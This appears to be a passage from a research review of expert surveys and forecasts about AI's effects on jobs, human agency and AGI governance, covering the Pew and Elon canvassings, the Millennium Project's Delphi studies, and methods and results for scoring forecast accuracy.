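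Treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario could bias this result, because the method then counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about the economy. The economists disagreed much more about the probability of slow progress, where the middle half of answers ran from 16.8 to 60 percent, than about the probability of rapid progress. But the effect is probably small, because the growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points. If the economists' probabilities for slow progress, given that progress is not rapid, had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, this would add (0.3 × 0.6)² ≈ 0.03 to a total variance of 2.2, or about 1.5 percent. Disagreement about AI progress would still be far less important than disagreement about its effects.

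A more serious problem, according to Karger and colleagues, is that two people can imagine different AI under the same label. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may picture AI that just meets the description while another pictures something far more capable. Their growth forecasts will differ, and the method will count that difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect was limited, because the respondents' written reasons suggest that they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways. The most common departure was to assume faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

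The two sides also describe different groups of people, so each could be right about its own group. Cunningham compares published estimates, including the most extreme ones, while Karger and colleagues measure disagreement among 69 economists, most of whom consider rapid progress unlikely.

Acemoglu's formula offers a rough test of Cunningham's claim. If AI could profitably do every task, with the same savings on each, the gain would be 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 15 percent over ten years, or about 1.4 percent a year. The exact figure means little because the formula works best for small changes. Still, it is twenty times Acemoglu's estimate, so assumptions about what AI can do matter a great deal. It is also far below 30 percent a year. Reaching that rate also requires assuming that AI will cut costs by much more than 27 percent, which is partly a claim about AI, or that firms will reinvest the gains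 in ever more machines and research, which is a claim about economics.

Acemoglu's 23 percent is hard to assign to either side, because whether firms can profitably automate a task depends on both how good the AI is and what workers cost. A future survey could avoid some of this confusion by describing AI in economic terms. It could ask what will happen to wages and growth if machines can do 10, 50 or 90 percent of today's tasks for less than people are paid, and ask separately when machines will reach each level.

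## What have the Pew and Elon University canvassings found?

Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, and Elon University in North Carolina email thousands of people a few multiple-choice questions about the future of digital life and ask them to explain their answers in writing. This method is much looser than that of Karger and colleagues' survey, in which economists each spent about eight hours on numerical forecasts.

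*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) counts 52 reports in the series. Pew and Elon published 49 of them together between 2004 and 2023, and Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center has continued alone since. There have been far fewer questionnaires than reports, because one questionnaire can produce several reports. For example, the 2023 report on human agency came from only the 15th joint canvassing.

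### How a canvassing works

The organizers keep a database of people who build, study or comment on technology. Some have been in it since an early study of predictions made about the internet between 1990 and 1995. For each new study the organizers add specialists in the topic, and invitees may share the link. Respondents answer the closed questions and then write as much as they like, under their own names or anonymously. Unlike a Delphi study, a canvassing has no second round. The organizers then sort the written answers into themes and print long extracts.

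Six of the reports asked these closed questions about AI, shortened here:

| Report | Answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, 2014 | 1,896 | Will AI and robots have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025? | Yes 48%, no 52% |
| Future of humans, 2018 | 979 | Will most people be better off in 2030, or will AI reduce their autonomy so much that they are not? | Better off 63%, not better off 37% |
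| Ethical design, 2021 | 602 | Will most AI systems follow ethical principles focused on the public good by 2030? | Yes 32%, no 68% |
| Human agency, 2023 | 540 | Will AI's design let people easily control most decisions they make with its help by 2035? | Yes 44%, no 56% |
| Being human, 2025 | 301 | How much will AI change people's capacities and behavior by 2035? | Deeply or fundamentally, over 60% |
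| Resilience, 2026 | 386 | When will AI play a significantly larger role in people's lives? | Within ten years, 82% |

The organizers invited over 12,000 people for Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), and at most 16 percent answered its question about jobs. For the 2023 report they invited over 10,000 people, and about 5 percent answered. Many respondents observe technology professionally rather than build it. In Pew's *The Future of Human Agency*, 37 percent of those who named their main area of interest were professors or teachers, 15 percent were futurists or consultants, and 7 percent developed or administered technology.

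The share of pessimistic respondents was 37 percent in 2018, 68 percent in 2021 and 56 percent in 2023. These figures can't be read as a trend, because the organizers asked a different question each time and a partly different group replied.

### What the yes-or-no questions left out

The 2018 question let respondents choose only between a future in which AI empowers people and leaves most of them better off, and one in which people lose so much autonomy that most are not better off. Someone who expected people to become healthier and richer while losing control of their lives would probably have had to choose "better off". That outcome is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. It is the most relevant outcome here, but the answers don't show how many respondents expected it.

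In their written answers, however, most respondents, including the optimists, worried about AI's long-term effects, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018). The first of the five concerns it lists is that people hand decisions to tools they don't understand and lose control over their lives. Another, "dependence lock-in", is that people who rely on machines gradually lose the ability to think and act without them. Andrew McLaughlin, a former technology official in the Obama White House, expected large benefits soon and "long-term negatives that can take decades to be recognizable". Someone with that view could sincerely choose "better off" for 2030 while still worrying about 2060.

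It is also unclear whether respondents were forecasting. The question asked what was most likely, but Anderson and colleagues describe the 63 percent as "hopeful". In the 2023 report, Pew says that the 44 percent "hope or expect" people to be in control. If some respondents chose the future they wanted, the percentages partly measure hope. Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018) reports that 25 people refused both options, and the percentages appear to exclude them.

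A "no" to the 2021 question is similarly hard to interpret. Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021) shows that the question asked whether most systems would follow principles "focused primarily on the public good". Software that plans a company's deliveries serves the company first, so someone could answer "no" without expecting any harm. The essays were more pessimistic, however. According to Elon University's *New Pew/Imagining the Internet report raises concerns about artificial intelligence*, a majority worried that AI would mainly serve profit and social control.

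The 2023 question was about how engineers will design AI, which only partly determines whether people will be in control. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher who took part, published his answer separately as *The Future of Human Agency* (2023). He expected that there would be technology that lets people stay in control, but doubted that people would be using it. For instance, when someone applies for credit, the lender chooses the software.

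Pew Research Center prints many such arguments from both sides. Paul Jones, an information scientist, pointed out that people can change a search engine's default settings but mostly don't, and that they trust automation more each time it pleases them. Christopher Savage, a legal expert, expected most people to get their AI from companies that want to steer their decisions. On the other side, Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology think tank, argued that people will be able to override most systems and that nobody will buy those that don't improve lives. His argument answers Savage's only if the buyer is also the person whose decisions the system affects, which is not the case with credit.

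Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a communication scholar, expected personal AI to follow its user's values, but he expected society to happily let AI make public policy without human control. Pew put his answer in the section on people who expect humans to stay in control, though for a study of gradual disempowerment it belongs at least as much with those who don't.

In 2025 Elon dropped the yes-or-no format. Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (2025) reports that a majority expected "deep and meaningful" or even greater change in human capacities and behavior. Boston Global Forum's *The 'father of the internet', World Leader in AIWS* puts this majority at over 60 percent of the 301 respondents. Elon also asked about 12 human traits. The experts expected more harm than good for nine of them, including empathy, deep thinking and individual agency, according to Imagining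 the Digital Future Center's *Public fears about the impact of AI systems*. The exceptions were curiosity, creativity and decision-making. People could lose agency without making worse decisions, for example by always following good advice.

### The 2026 study of resilience

For the latest study, Elon invited over 4,000 people between December 2025 and February 2026, half of whom it had added to its database in the previous six months. Of the 386 who responded, 251 wrote something and more than 160 of these wrote detailed essays. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* gives the results of the closed questions, which about 330 to 360 people answered:

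| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems? | Within 10 years 82%, in 10 to 20 years 13% |
| How much of human activity and decisions will AI then "influence, guide or control"? | Nearly all 19%, most 37%, about half 24%, less 18% |
| How will most people feel about this? | More satisfied 31%, equally satisfied and dissatisfied 33%, more dissatisfied 32% |
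| How resilient will most people be? | Very 10%, somewhat 43%, a little 36%, not at all 9% |

Anderson and Rainie's summary instead puts the 13 percent at 20 to 30 years away and reports 33 percent satisfied and 31 percent dissatisfied, which reverses the order of the two groups.

The second row covers influencing, guiding and controlling, which are very different things, so the 56 percent who expected AI to reach most or nearly all human activity may not all have been forecasting a loss of control. A map app influences which road a driver takes, while a bank's software may decide whether someone gets a loan. Two respondents could both choose "most" even if one imagined better advice and the other imagined the end of self-government.

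In Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026), co-author Janna Anderson describes the respondents' main worry as a steady transfer of agency that people find harder and harder to question or even notice, "not a single catastrophic AI event". The transfer can look like progress at first, while human judgement and accountability weaken. This is a diffuse risk almost by definition. Not everyone shared this emphasis. Mikhail Samin, who co-founded an AI safety institute, expected AI to end human existence, and the AI researcher David Krueger thought that preventing extinction should come before any other work on resilience.

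The essays also suggest how the transfer might happen. An anonymous computer scientist wrote that each person will keep making the shortsighted choice to rely on AI. If so, society could end up somewhere few people would have chosen, even though no one forced them. Alf Rehn, who studies innovation, warned that AI spreads responsibility so widely that an organization can seem stable after its people have stopped deciding anything. Many respondents expected most people to accept AI's influence passively and feel no need for resilience, in which case satisfaction surveys would not detect the loss.

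In another essay, Nigel Cameron, a technology policy specialist, predicted that governments will keep lowering the retirement age as AI eliminates jobs, so employment will stay fairly high. A researcher who tracked only the unemployment rate might conclude that little had happened. Labor force participation would be a more informative indicator, because it falls when people retire early.

These ideas are worth having whether or not they are common, which is hard to tell because Anderson and Rainie's summary doesn't count how many essays raised each theme. They open it by claiming that the "vast majority" of respondents wanted a coordinated "resilience infrastructure", but none of the published closed questions asked about this, and only 65 percent of respondents wrote anything. The essay prompt also asked what new vulnerabilities might arise and "what actions must we take right now", which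 invites worries and calls for action.

Language models may also have made the essays more alike. Of the 197 essay writers who answered a question about using them, 26 percent said they had done so at least somewhat. Anderson and Rainie also consulted models when looking for themes, but made the final choice of themes themselves.

The organizers were surprised that respondents insisted institutions had to act first. Lee Rainie, the other author, said they had written the questions with individual resilience in mind. A survey with only closed questions about individuals would not have picked up that view.

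### Pew's separate survey of AI experts

Pew has also surveyed AI specialists more systematically. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,013 experts with 5,410 US adults, who all answered in the second half of 2024.

To find the experts, Pew Research Center listed everyone in the United States who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences covered research, business, government and ethics. The list had 8,377 names, and Pew emailed the 7,933 people whose addresses it could find. Few replied at first, so Pew rewrote the invitation and, after a test, offered a $25 gift card. About 13 percent took part. The public sample came from a standing panel that Pew recruits by mailing randomly chosen addresses.

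| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned that AI will weaken human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

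The experts were far more optimistic about AI but were just as likely as the public to want more control. Most people in both groups also worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much, and only about one in ten in each group expected AI to be good for elections. Optimism about AI's overall effect therefore doesn't imply confidence that people will keep control, as the 2018 essays also showed.

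Unlike the canvassings' database, the conference list makes it clear whom Pew tried to reach, but the experts who replied may still differ from those who didn't. Pew could weight the public's answers to match the US population, but it left the experts' answers unweighted because nobody has reliable figures on the population of AI experts. The lack of weighting matters because 63 percent of the male experts but only 36 percent of the female experts expected a positive effect. Together with the overall figure of 56 percent, these numbers imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been just under 50 percent, still far above the public's 17 percent.

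Elon University found a gap in the same direction with a different group of experts. Its *Poll* describes a July 2025 survey of 1,005 US adults about the 12 human traits from the canvassing. Respondents expected more harm than good for all 12.

### Were the experts right about jobs in 2025?

The 2014 question is still hard to score, even though its deadline has passed. By the US government's count, employers had roughly 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than at the start of 2014, and unemployment had fallen from 6.6 percent to a little over 4 percent. There was no sign of the "masses of people who are effectively unemployable" that many of the pessimists feared.

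However, the question was whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created. The right answer would be "yes" if they displaced 3 million US jobs and created 2 million, and "no" if they displaced 2 million and created 3 million. Total employment could grow by 20 million in either case, depending on the rest of the economy. Nobody keeps a count of the jobs that AI creates and destroys. The *New York Times* reporter John Markoff complained at the time that the organizers had left out the answer he believed in, "too hard to predict".

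The people who answered "no" had very different reasons. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's inventors, argued that technology has always created more jobs than it destroyed. David Clark of MIT doubted that machines would be truly autonomous by 2025, and Jari Arkko of Ericsson thought that some of the technology would take much longer to spread. High employment in 2025 fits both explanations, but Cerf's implies that there will be little to fear from better machines in 2040, while Clark's and Arkko's implies that most of the job losses could still be to come.

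Respondents also made more specific predictions, which are easier to check. Cerf expected self-driving cars by 2025 and thought a Google search would become a conversation. By then, driverless taxis were operating in several US cities, and Google had added a conversational mode to its search. Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst, expected robots to deliver pizzas and raise food, and thought doctors would look at X-rays only when AI systems disagreed. None of this was normal in 2025. Both men knew the industry well, and a reader in 2014 had no obvious way to tell whose predictions would hold up better.

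The canvassing was more useful as an early list of mechanisms. In 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, several respondents warned that automation would move from factories to offices, and named legal clerks, paralegals and medical secretaries as likely targets. The recent fall in employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations may be an early sign of this shift. But the same report includes confident claims that machines would never manage work requiring creativity or problem-solving, which AI systems now do routinely. A researcher could have used the 2014 answers to decide which occupations to watch, but not to estimate how many jobs would disappear.

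## What have the Millennium Project's global Delphi studies found?

The Millennium Project is an international network of futures researchers, who study how societies might develop over decades. Theodore Gordon, co-author of the 1964 RAND study, founded it in 1996 with Jerome Glenn, who still runs it. According to Erwin's *Additional Reading*, it began under the American Council for the United Nations University and became independent in 2009. It has over 70 "Nodes", local groups of people and institutions that translate questionnaires, hold workshops and choose whom to invite. By its own count, more than 4,500 experts have taken part in its research (Millennium Project, 2026). Like the Pew and Elon canvassings, its studies mainly collect ideas, but participants also rate them.

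### How many people could be out of work?

The project's largest study of employment, Work/Technology 2050, began with a real-time Delphi, which has no fixed rounds. Daheim and Wintermann report in *2050* that the Nodes chose all 298 participants. Seventy percent came from Europe or North America, and men outnumbered women four to one.

The Millennium Project asked respondents what percentage of the world "could be unemployed" if social, political and economic systems stayed the same while technology and globalization advanced. The average answers were 11 percent for 2020, 16 for 2030, 20 for 2040 and 24 for 2050, compared with about 6 percent at the time of the survey. Extrapolations' *Unemployment Rates to 2050* reports that these averages came from 279 responses. Some respondents expected 50 percent or even near-total unemployment by 2050.

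These numbers are hard to interpret. Some respondents may have read "could" as asking for their best estimate, and others as asking for a worst case. "Percentage of the world" might refer to the workforce or to everyone alive. Respondents also had to assume that systems stay the same, so those who expected governments to respond had to leave that out of their estimates.

Respondents with more forecasting experience expected an average of 27 percent unemployment in 2050, while the less experienced expected 21 percent. Daheim and Wintermann conclude that the more people knew about forecasting and technology, the more unemployment they expected. But respondents rated their own expertise, and their forecasts for 2020, the first target date, give little reason to trust it. Those with more technological expertise expected 14 percent, and the whole panel expected 11 percent. Actual global unemployment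 in 2020 was between 6 and 7 percent, even though it was the first year of the pandemic.

In its final report, The Millennium Project (2019) states that "a growing body" of AI experts believes half the world could be unemployed by 2050. That figure is twice the average from the project's own panel in the earlier survey, which used almost the same assumptions.

### Three scenarios and 93 proposals

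Glenn used the survey to write three scenarios for 2050, and participants in further Delphis reviewed the drafts. In the business-as-usual scenario, corporations have often outgrown government control, and 1 billion people in a workforce of 6 billion are unemployed or between jobs. That is 17 percent, well below the panel's 24 percent, so the scenarios follow the survey's numbers only loosely. In the second scenario, governments fail to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), unemployment soars in the 2030s, and states eventually share power with large companies, militias and organized crime. In the third, governments phase in a basic income, most people work on what interests them, and truck drivers buy stakes in the self-driving trucks that replace them.

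Nobody assigned probabilities to the scenarios, so a government can't use them to work out which future to expect. But they gave people something concrete to discuss at around 30 workshops in about 20 countries. The workshops produced over 250 suggestions, which the organizers condensed into 93 actions. Five panels then rated how effective and feasible each action would be. The table uses the effectiveness ratings from The Millennium Project's *Work/Technology 2050* (2019).

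| Panel | Highest-rated action | Lowest-rated action |
|---|---|---|
| Education (out of 5) | Teach creativity, critical thinking and ethics: 4.18 | Make self-employment seem normal in schools: 3.01 |
| Business and labor (out of 5) | Create ethical, aesthetic and social value: 3.57 | A worldwide computer game about self-employment: 2.64 |
| Culture (out of 5) | Turn libraries and old post offices into creative hubs: 3.69 | An "Integrity Idol" based on popular culture: 2.91 |
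| Government (out of 10) | A national technology forecasting agency: 7.12 | A tax on robots' work: 5.84 |
| Science (out of 10) | Explain science better to the public: 7.41 | Support migration into space: 5.86 |

The ratings are only weak evidence of which ideas are better. All 22 government actions had average ratings between 5.84 and 7.12. If 100 people rated each action and their ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, each average would have a standard error of 0.2, so much of the ranking could be due to chance.

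The panels also rated highly some actions that would employ people like themselves. The government panel ranked a forecasting agency first, and the education panel ranked teaching about possible futures second. Distributing the study itself was one of the 17 cultural actions, and the panel ranked it sixth for effectiveness and first for feasibility.

The panels rated how much each action would improve "long-range work-technology prospects", but the study didn't define an improvement, so later events can't show whether 7.12 was the right rating for a forecasting agency. If a robot tax protected workers' income but slowed growth, for example, people could disagree about whether it had been effective.

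Two of the 93 proposed actions would help researchers who study slow economic change, whatever ratings they received. One is to calculate when a country could afford a basic income. While writing the third scenario, Glenn found no country that had done this. The other is to develop indicators that show early when a country is heading in a bad direction.

### The views of 55 prominent people

The Millennium Project's study of AGI had three phases. For the first, described in its *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), a committee wrote 22 questions and chose 55 experts and "thought leaders" from the United States, China, Europe, Canada and Russia. The group included AI researchers and company heads, but also the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a science fiction author.

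The organizers invited the experts to answer whichever questions they liked. According to slides by The Millennium Project (2023), the team interviewed only about 25 of them and used written answers or online statements for the rest. Sam Altman's views, for example, came from YouTube and OpenAI's blog. The project's 2026 press release nevertheless describes "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers".

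The difference matters because researchers can't ask a speaker in a video to clarify a point, and a company head speaking in public may be addressing investors or regulators. Because people skipped questions, the number who mentioned a risk also doesn't show how many worry about it.

The answers show how far prominent people disagreed in 2023. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI might be a few years or perhaps a decade away. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the missing ideas would take at least ten years to emerge and perhaps another ten to work at the scale of AGI. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wanted developers to abandon generative models. The question closest to gradual disempowerment was how treaties could prevent power from becoming more centralized and crowding others out.

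### Rules for AGI

The second phase was a real-time Delphi that ran from November 15 to December 31, 2023. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) describes it as a survey of 335 people from 65 countries, but that is almost certainly the number of people who signed in. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) puts that number at 338. Only 229 of them answered at least one question, so about a third answered none. The organizers don't mind this, because visitors could still learn from reading the proposals. The count of 65 countries also includes everyone who signed in, so the answers may have come from fewer countries.

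Participants rated 41 possible requirements for governing AGI. The organizers reported the percentage who gave each one a 9 or 10, and these were the three highest and three lowest:

| Requirement | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI can't disable its human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI | 74% |
| Unauthorized people or machines can't operate or change an AGI | 73% |
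| An AGI has a "self-reflective and compassionate capability" | 29% |
| Built-in software lets authorities audit every AGI continuously | 29% |
| A UN agency learns from how inspectors verify weapons treaties | 28% |

A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean people opposed a requirement. If 28 percent rated the last one 9 or 10, the other 72 percent could all have rated it 8 or all rated it 1.

Participants also used the scale in different ways. One liked the idea of UN software inside every AGI but gave it only a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. Someone who found it feasible but not very important could give the same score. Another participant gave a 10 to monitoring for signs of superintelligence, mostly to make further discussion more likely. Turoff's policy Delphi reduces this problem by having participants rate desirability and feasibility separately, as the project had done for its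 93 actions on work.

The ratings had little influence on the recommendations. The executive summary recommends all three of the lowest-rated requirements and puts learning from weapons treaties first in its list for the UN. Someone who read only the summary could easily assume the panel had strongly endorsed these requirements.

Few of the 41 requirements deal with slow social harm, and most concern security, audits and off-switches. An AGI could meet requirements to identify itself as AI, keep perfect records and leave its off-switch alone, and still take over most paid work. One requirement that does address social harm is that AGI should reinforce human development instead of turning people into commodities, which 51 percent of respondents rated 9 or 10. Sixty-eight percent gave those ratings to a ban on subliminal or psychological manipulation. That ban fits poorly with the project's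 own third scenario for 2050, which presents it as progress that "memetic engineers" place messages in advertisements to change the culture.

### Five models of global governance

Participants also rated how effective five international arrangements would be. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% | 20% |
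| A UN agency for AGI that shares tasks with existing agencies | 47% | 24% |
| Decentralized AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centers | 42% | 36% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% |

Between 179 and 190 people rated each model. Even if they had been a random sample, each percentage would have a margin of error of about seven points, so the ranking is weak evidence that a model is better than the one ranked just below it. The fourth model, which Glenn credits in his slides to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, was the most divisive. One participant objected that anyone with a good gaming computer can develop AI, while another thought global consolidation was necessary.

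Participants rated the decentralized model almost as highly as the UN agency, although the two are close to opposites. Several commented that decentralized development would happen anyway. If this affected their ratings, the 45 percent partly reflects how likely they thought the model was, rather than how well they thought it would work.

The participants' comments are more informative than the percentages. One participant called the UN the only feasible place for global AI governance, and another called it untrustworthy. Some wanted to copy aviation, where countries license pilots and aircraft under shared international rules, while others preferred drug regulation, where companies must test a product before selling it. One person thought AGI would probably come first from unregulated military research, but the questions about requirements covered only nonmilitary systems. Another pointed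 out that Asimov's laws of robotics, which 60 percent had rated 9 or 10, are fictional and that Asimov himself repeatedly showed them to be inadequate.

### From the survey to the United Nations

Glenn published the first two phases in a 2025 book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. SAFN's *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), an announcement by the project's South Asian network, calls it the most extensive international assessment to date. The book includes a version of the self-actualization story from the earlier study of work, but not the two darker stories.

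The third phase consists of five scenarios for AGI governance up to 2035, ranging from failure to success. Five people wrote them, including Glenn and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel leads SingularityNET, a network that appeared in the Delphi as an example of decentralized AGI. The project released all three phases in August 2026 as a 169-page report, *Future AI–AGI*.

The study also reached the UN indirectly, through the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents that dw2's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025) compares to Britain's House of Lords. According to the project's web page *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the council asked Glenn to chair an expert panel because of this work. The panel's proposals, described in The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations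 for the United Nations* (2025), include a special session of the General Assembly, a global observatory and a system for certifying safe AGI. The panel also wanted the UN to consider a convention and a new agency.

The panel's members spoke for themselves, although NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* reported what they said as a warning from the United Nations. The General Assembly has since created a separate scientific panel of its own, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

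The panel's proposals resemble those in the Delphi, but the resemblance is not independent confirmation. Glenn led both projects, and three of the other eight panel members (Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn) were among the 55 people in the first phase. Russell also took part in the Delphi.

### What a broad panel can and can't do

The organizers argue that AGI governance will fail if only powerful states and a small circle of experts design it, and that trusted rules will need lawyers, diplomats and ethicists as well as engineers. Goertzel adds in his foreword to Glenn's book that including many perspectives is fair and also necessary in practice, because it builds the trust that governance requires.

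This is a good reason to ask widely about rules that people everywhere would have to accept. For instance, one participant warned that some countries would refuse to let a UN agency inspect AGI code at random, and suggested giving that power to national agencies instead. Negotiators would want to know this before drafting a treaty. The Millennium Project's Delphi also had a wider geographic reach than many AI surveys. About 40 percent of its participants came from outside Europe and North America, though only 3 percent came from Africa. In the Delphi study of 272 experts, roughly 20 percent came from outside Europe and North America.

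However, a panel drawn from many countries may still hold a narrow range of opinions. The Nodes recruited much of the panel through their own contacts, and the participant list includes many futurists. It also includes the project's two founders, Glenn and Gordon, and three people who now sit on its board with Glenn. People who have spent years in a network devoted to global cooperation may be unusually likely to think such cooperation will work.

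The questions also favored global governance. The first question was what a UN agency for AGI should include, not whether there should be one. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the UN, Glenn argues that a global governance system will be needed even if countries agree on how to build AGI safely. Participants who disagreed could say so in the comments or give low ratings, but no question let them vote against global governance. So the executive summary's statement that most of the panel agreed on the need for both global and national governance doesn't rest on a direct vote.

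The questionnaire also left out a pause in AGI development. The futurist David Wood helped write the 22 questions and conducted some of the interviews, but in dw2's *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (2025) he writes that he now considers a pause more important than working out how to govern AGI as it emerges. He estimates about a two-thirds chance that the world will pause, while one of his readers estimated 1 percent. The Delphi didn't collect probabilities, so it can't show which estimate its participants would have agreed with.

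The project could keep its broad panel and also ask for the chance that at least 20 countries will require licenses for advanced AI by 2035, and the chance that workers' share of income will fall even if that happens. It could also add "no global agency" and "a pause" to its list of governance models.

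## How accurate have such judgements been?

Researchers have begun to compare forecasts with what happened, mostly for forecasts about technology over periods of a few years. If the Millennium Project were to ask for the chance that workers' share of income will fall, someone would eventually have to check the answers in the same way.

### Scoring a quantile forecast

Statisticians call Murphy and colleagues' penalty for quantiles **pinball loss**. For an answer *x* to quantile *q* and an outcome *y*, it is

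*L* = max(*q* × (*y* − *x*), (1 − *q*) × (*x* − *y*)).

The researcher adds up the losses for all of the expert's quantiles, and a lower total is better.

Suppose two invented experts, Ines and Hugo, forecast the share of US work hours in which people would use generative AI at the end of 2025. For the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, Ines says 3.5, 4 and 4.5 percent, and Hugo says 3, 6 and 12. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a measured figure of 5.7 percent. Ines's loss is therefore 0.25 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 1.7 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 2.30. The table also shows both experts' losses for other outcomes. The last column is for someone who assumes no change from late 2024 and answers 4.1 percent for all three percentiles.

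| Outcome | Ines | Hugo | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.15 |
| **5.7% (actual)** | 2.30 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 8% | 5.75 | 3.25 | 5.85 |

Hugo's range contained the actual figure and Ines's didn't, but she still scores slightly better because his range was so wide. One question can't show who is the better forecaster, since Hugo would have won easily if the actual figure had been 8 percent. Comparing them takes many questions, and the researchers have to put those on a common scale first. Otherwise a revenue question in billions of dollars would far outweigh one in percentage points.

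Neither expert did much better than a forecast of no change. Comparing experts with a simple rule like this matters for slow risks, because forecasts of a quantity that hardly changes can look impressive without any skill.

### RAND's forecasts, half a century later

Nobody seems to have scored RAND's 1964 forecasts this way. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short article for RAND, lists examples of hits and misses but gives no hit rate. The hits include artificial organs, automatic translation and robots that have eliminated some jobs. The clearest failure was one panelist's prediction that armies would control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground.

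The claim about robots would have come true in almost any future, because it gives no number of jobs. The item on personality-changing drugs, whose final median date was 1983, is also vague. Millions of people now take antidepressants, but somebody would have to decide whether these change personality.

The population forecast is easier to check, and it was badly wrong. According to Bauman, the experts expected 8 billion people by 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020. The panel had answered the study's best question about gradual change, but a well-designed question doesn't make up for missing knowledge.

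For *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to look back at their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become disillusioned with the project.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts from the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and domain experts tried to change each other's minds, have been scored. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to what AI later achieved.

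| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply skeptical of new technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

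Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering on their own subject were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

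These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. Labor's share of income also moves slowly, so a trend line may forecast it as well as an expert panel over the next few years. Experts would add more if they could predict when a trend will break, but outside AI, the tournament has so far provided little evidence about whether they can.

### Faster than almost everyone expected

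Forecasters were already misjudging AI progress before the tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

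Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, compared more recent forecasts with events up to October 2026. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. The revenue figures are yearly rates.

| Indicator | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached by spring 2026 |
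| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's own FrontierMath forecast was higher than most but still more than three years too slow. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that overestimated the speed of progress, though only slightly. Developments they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

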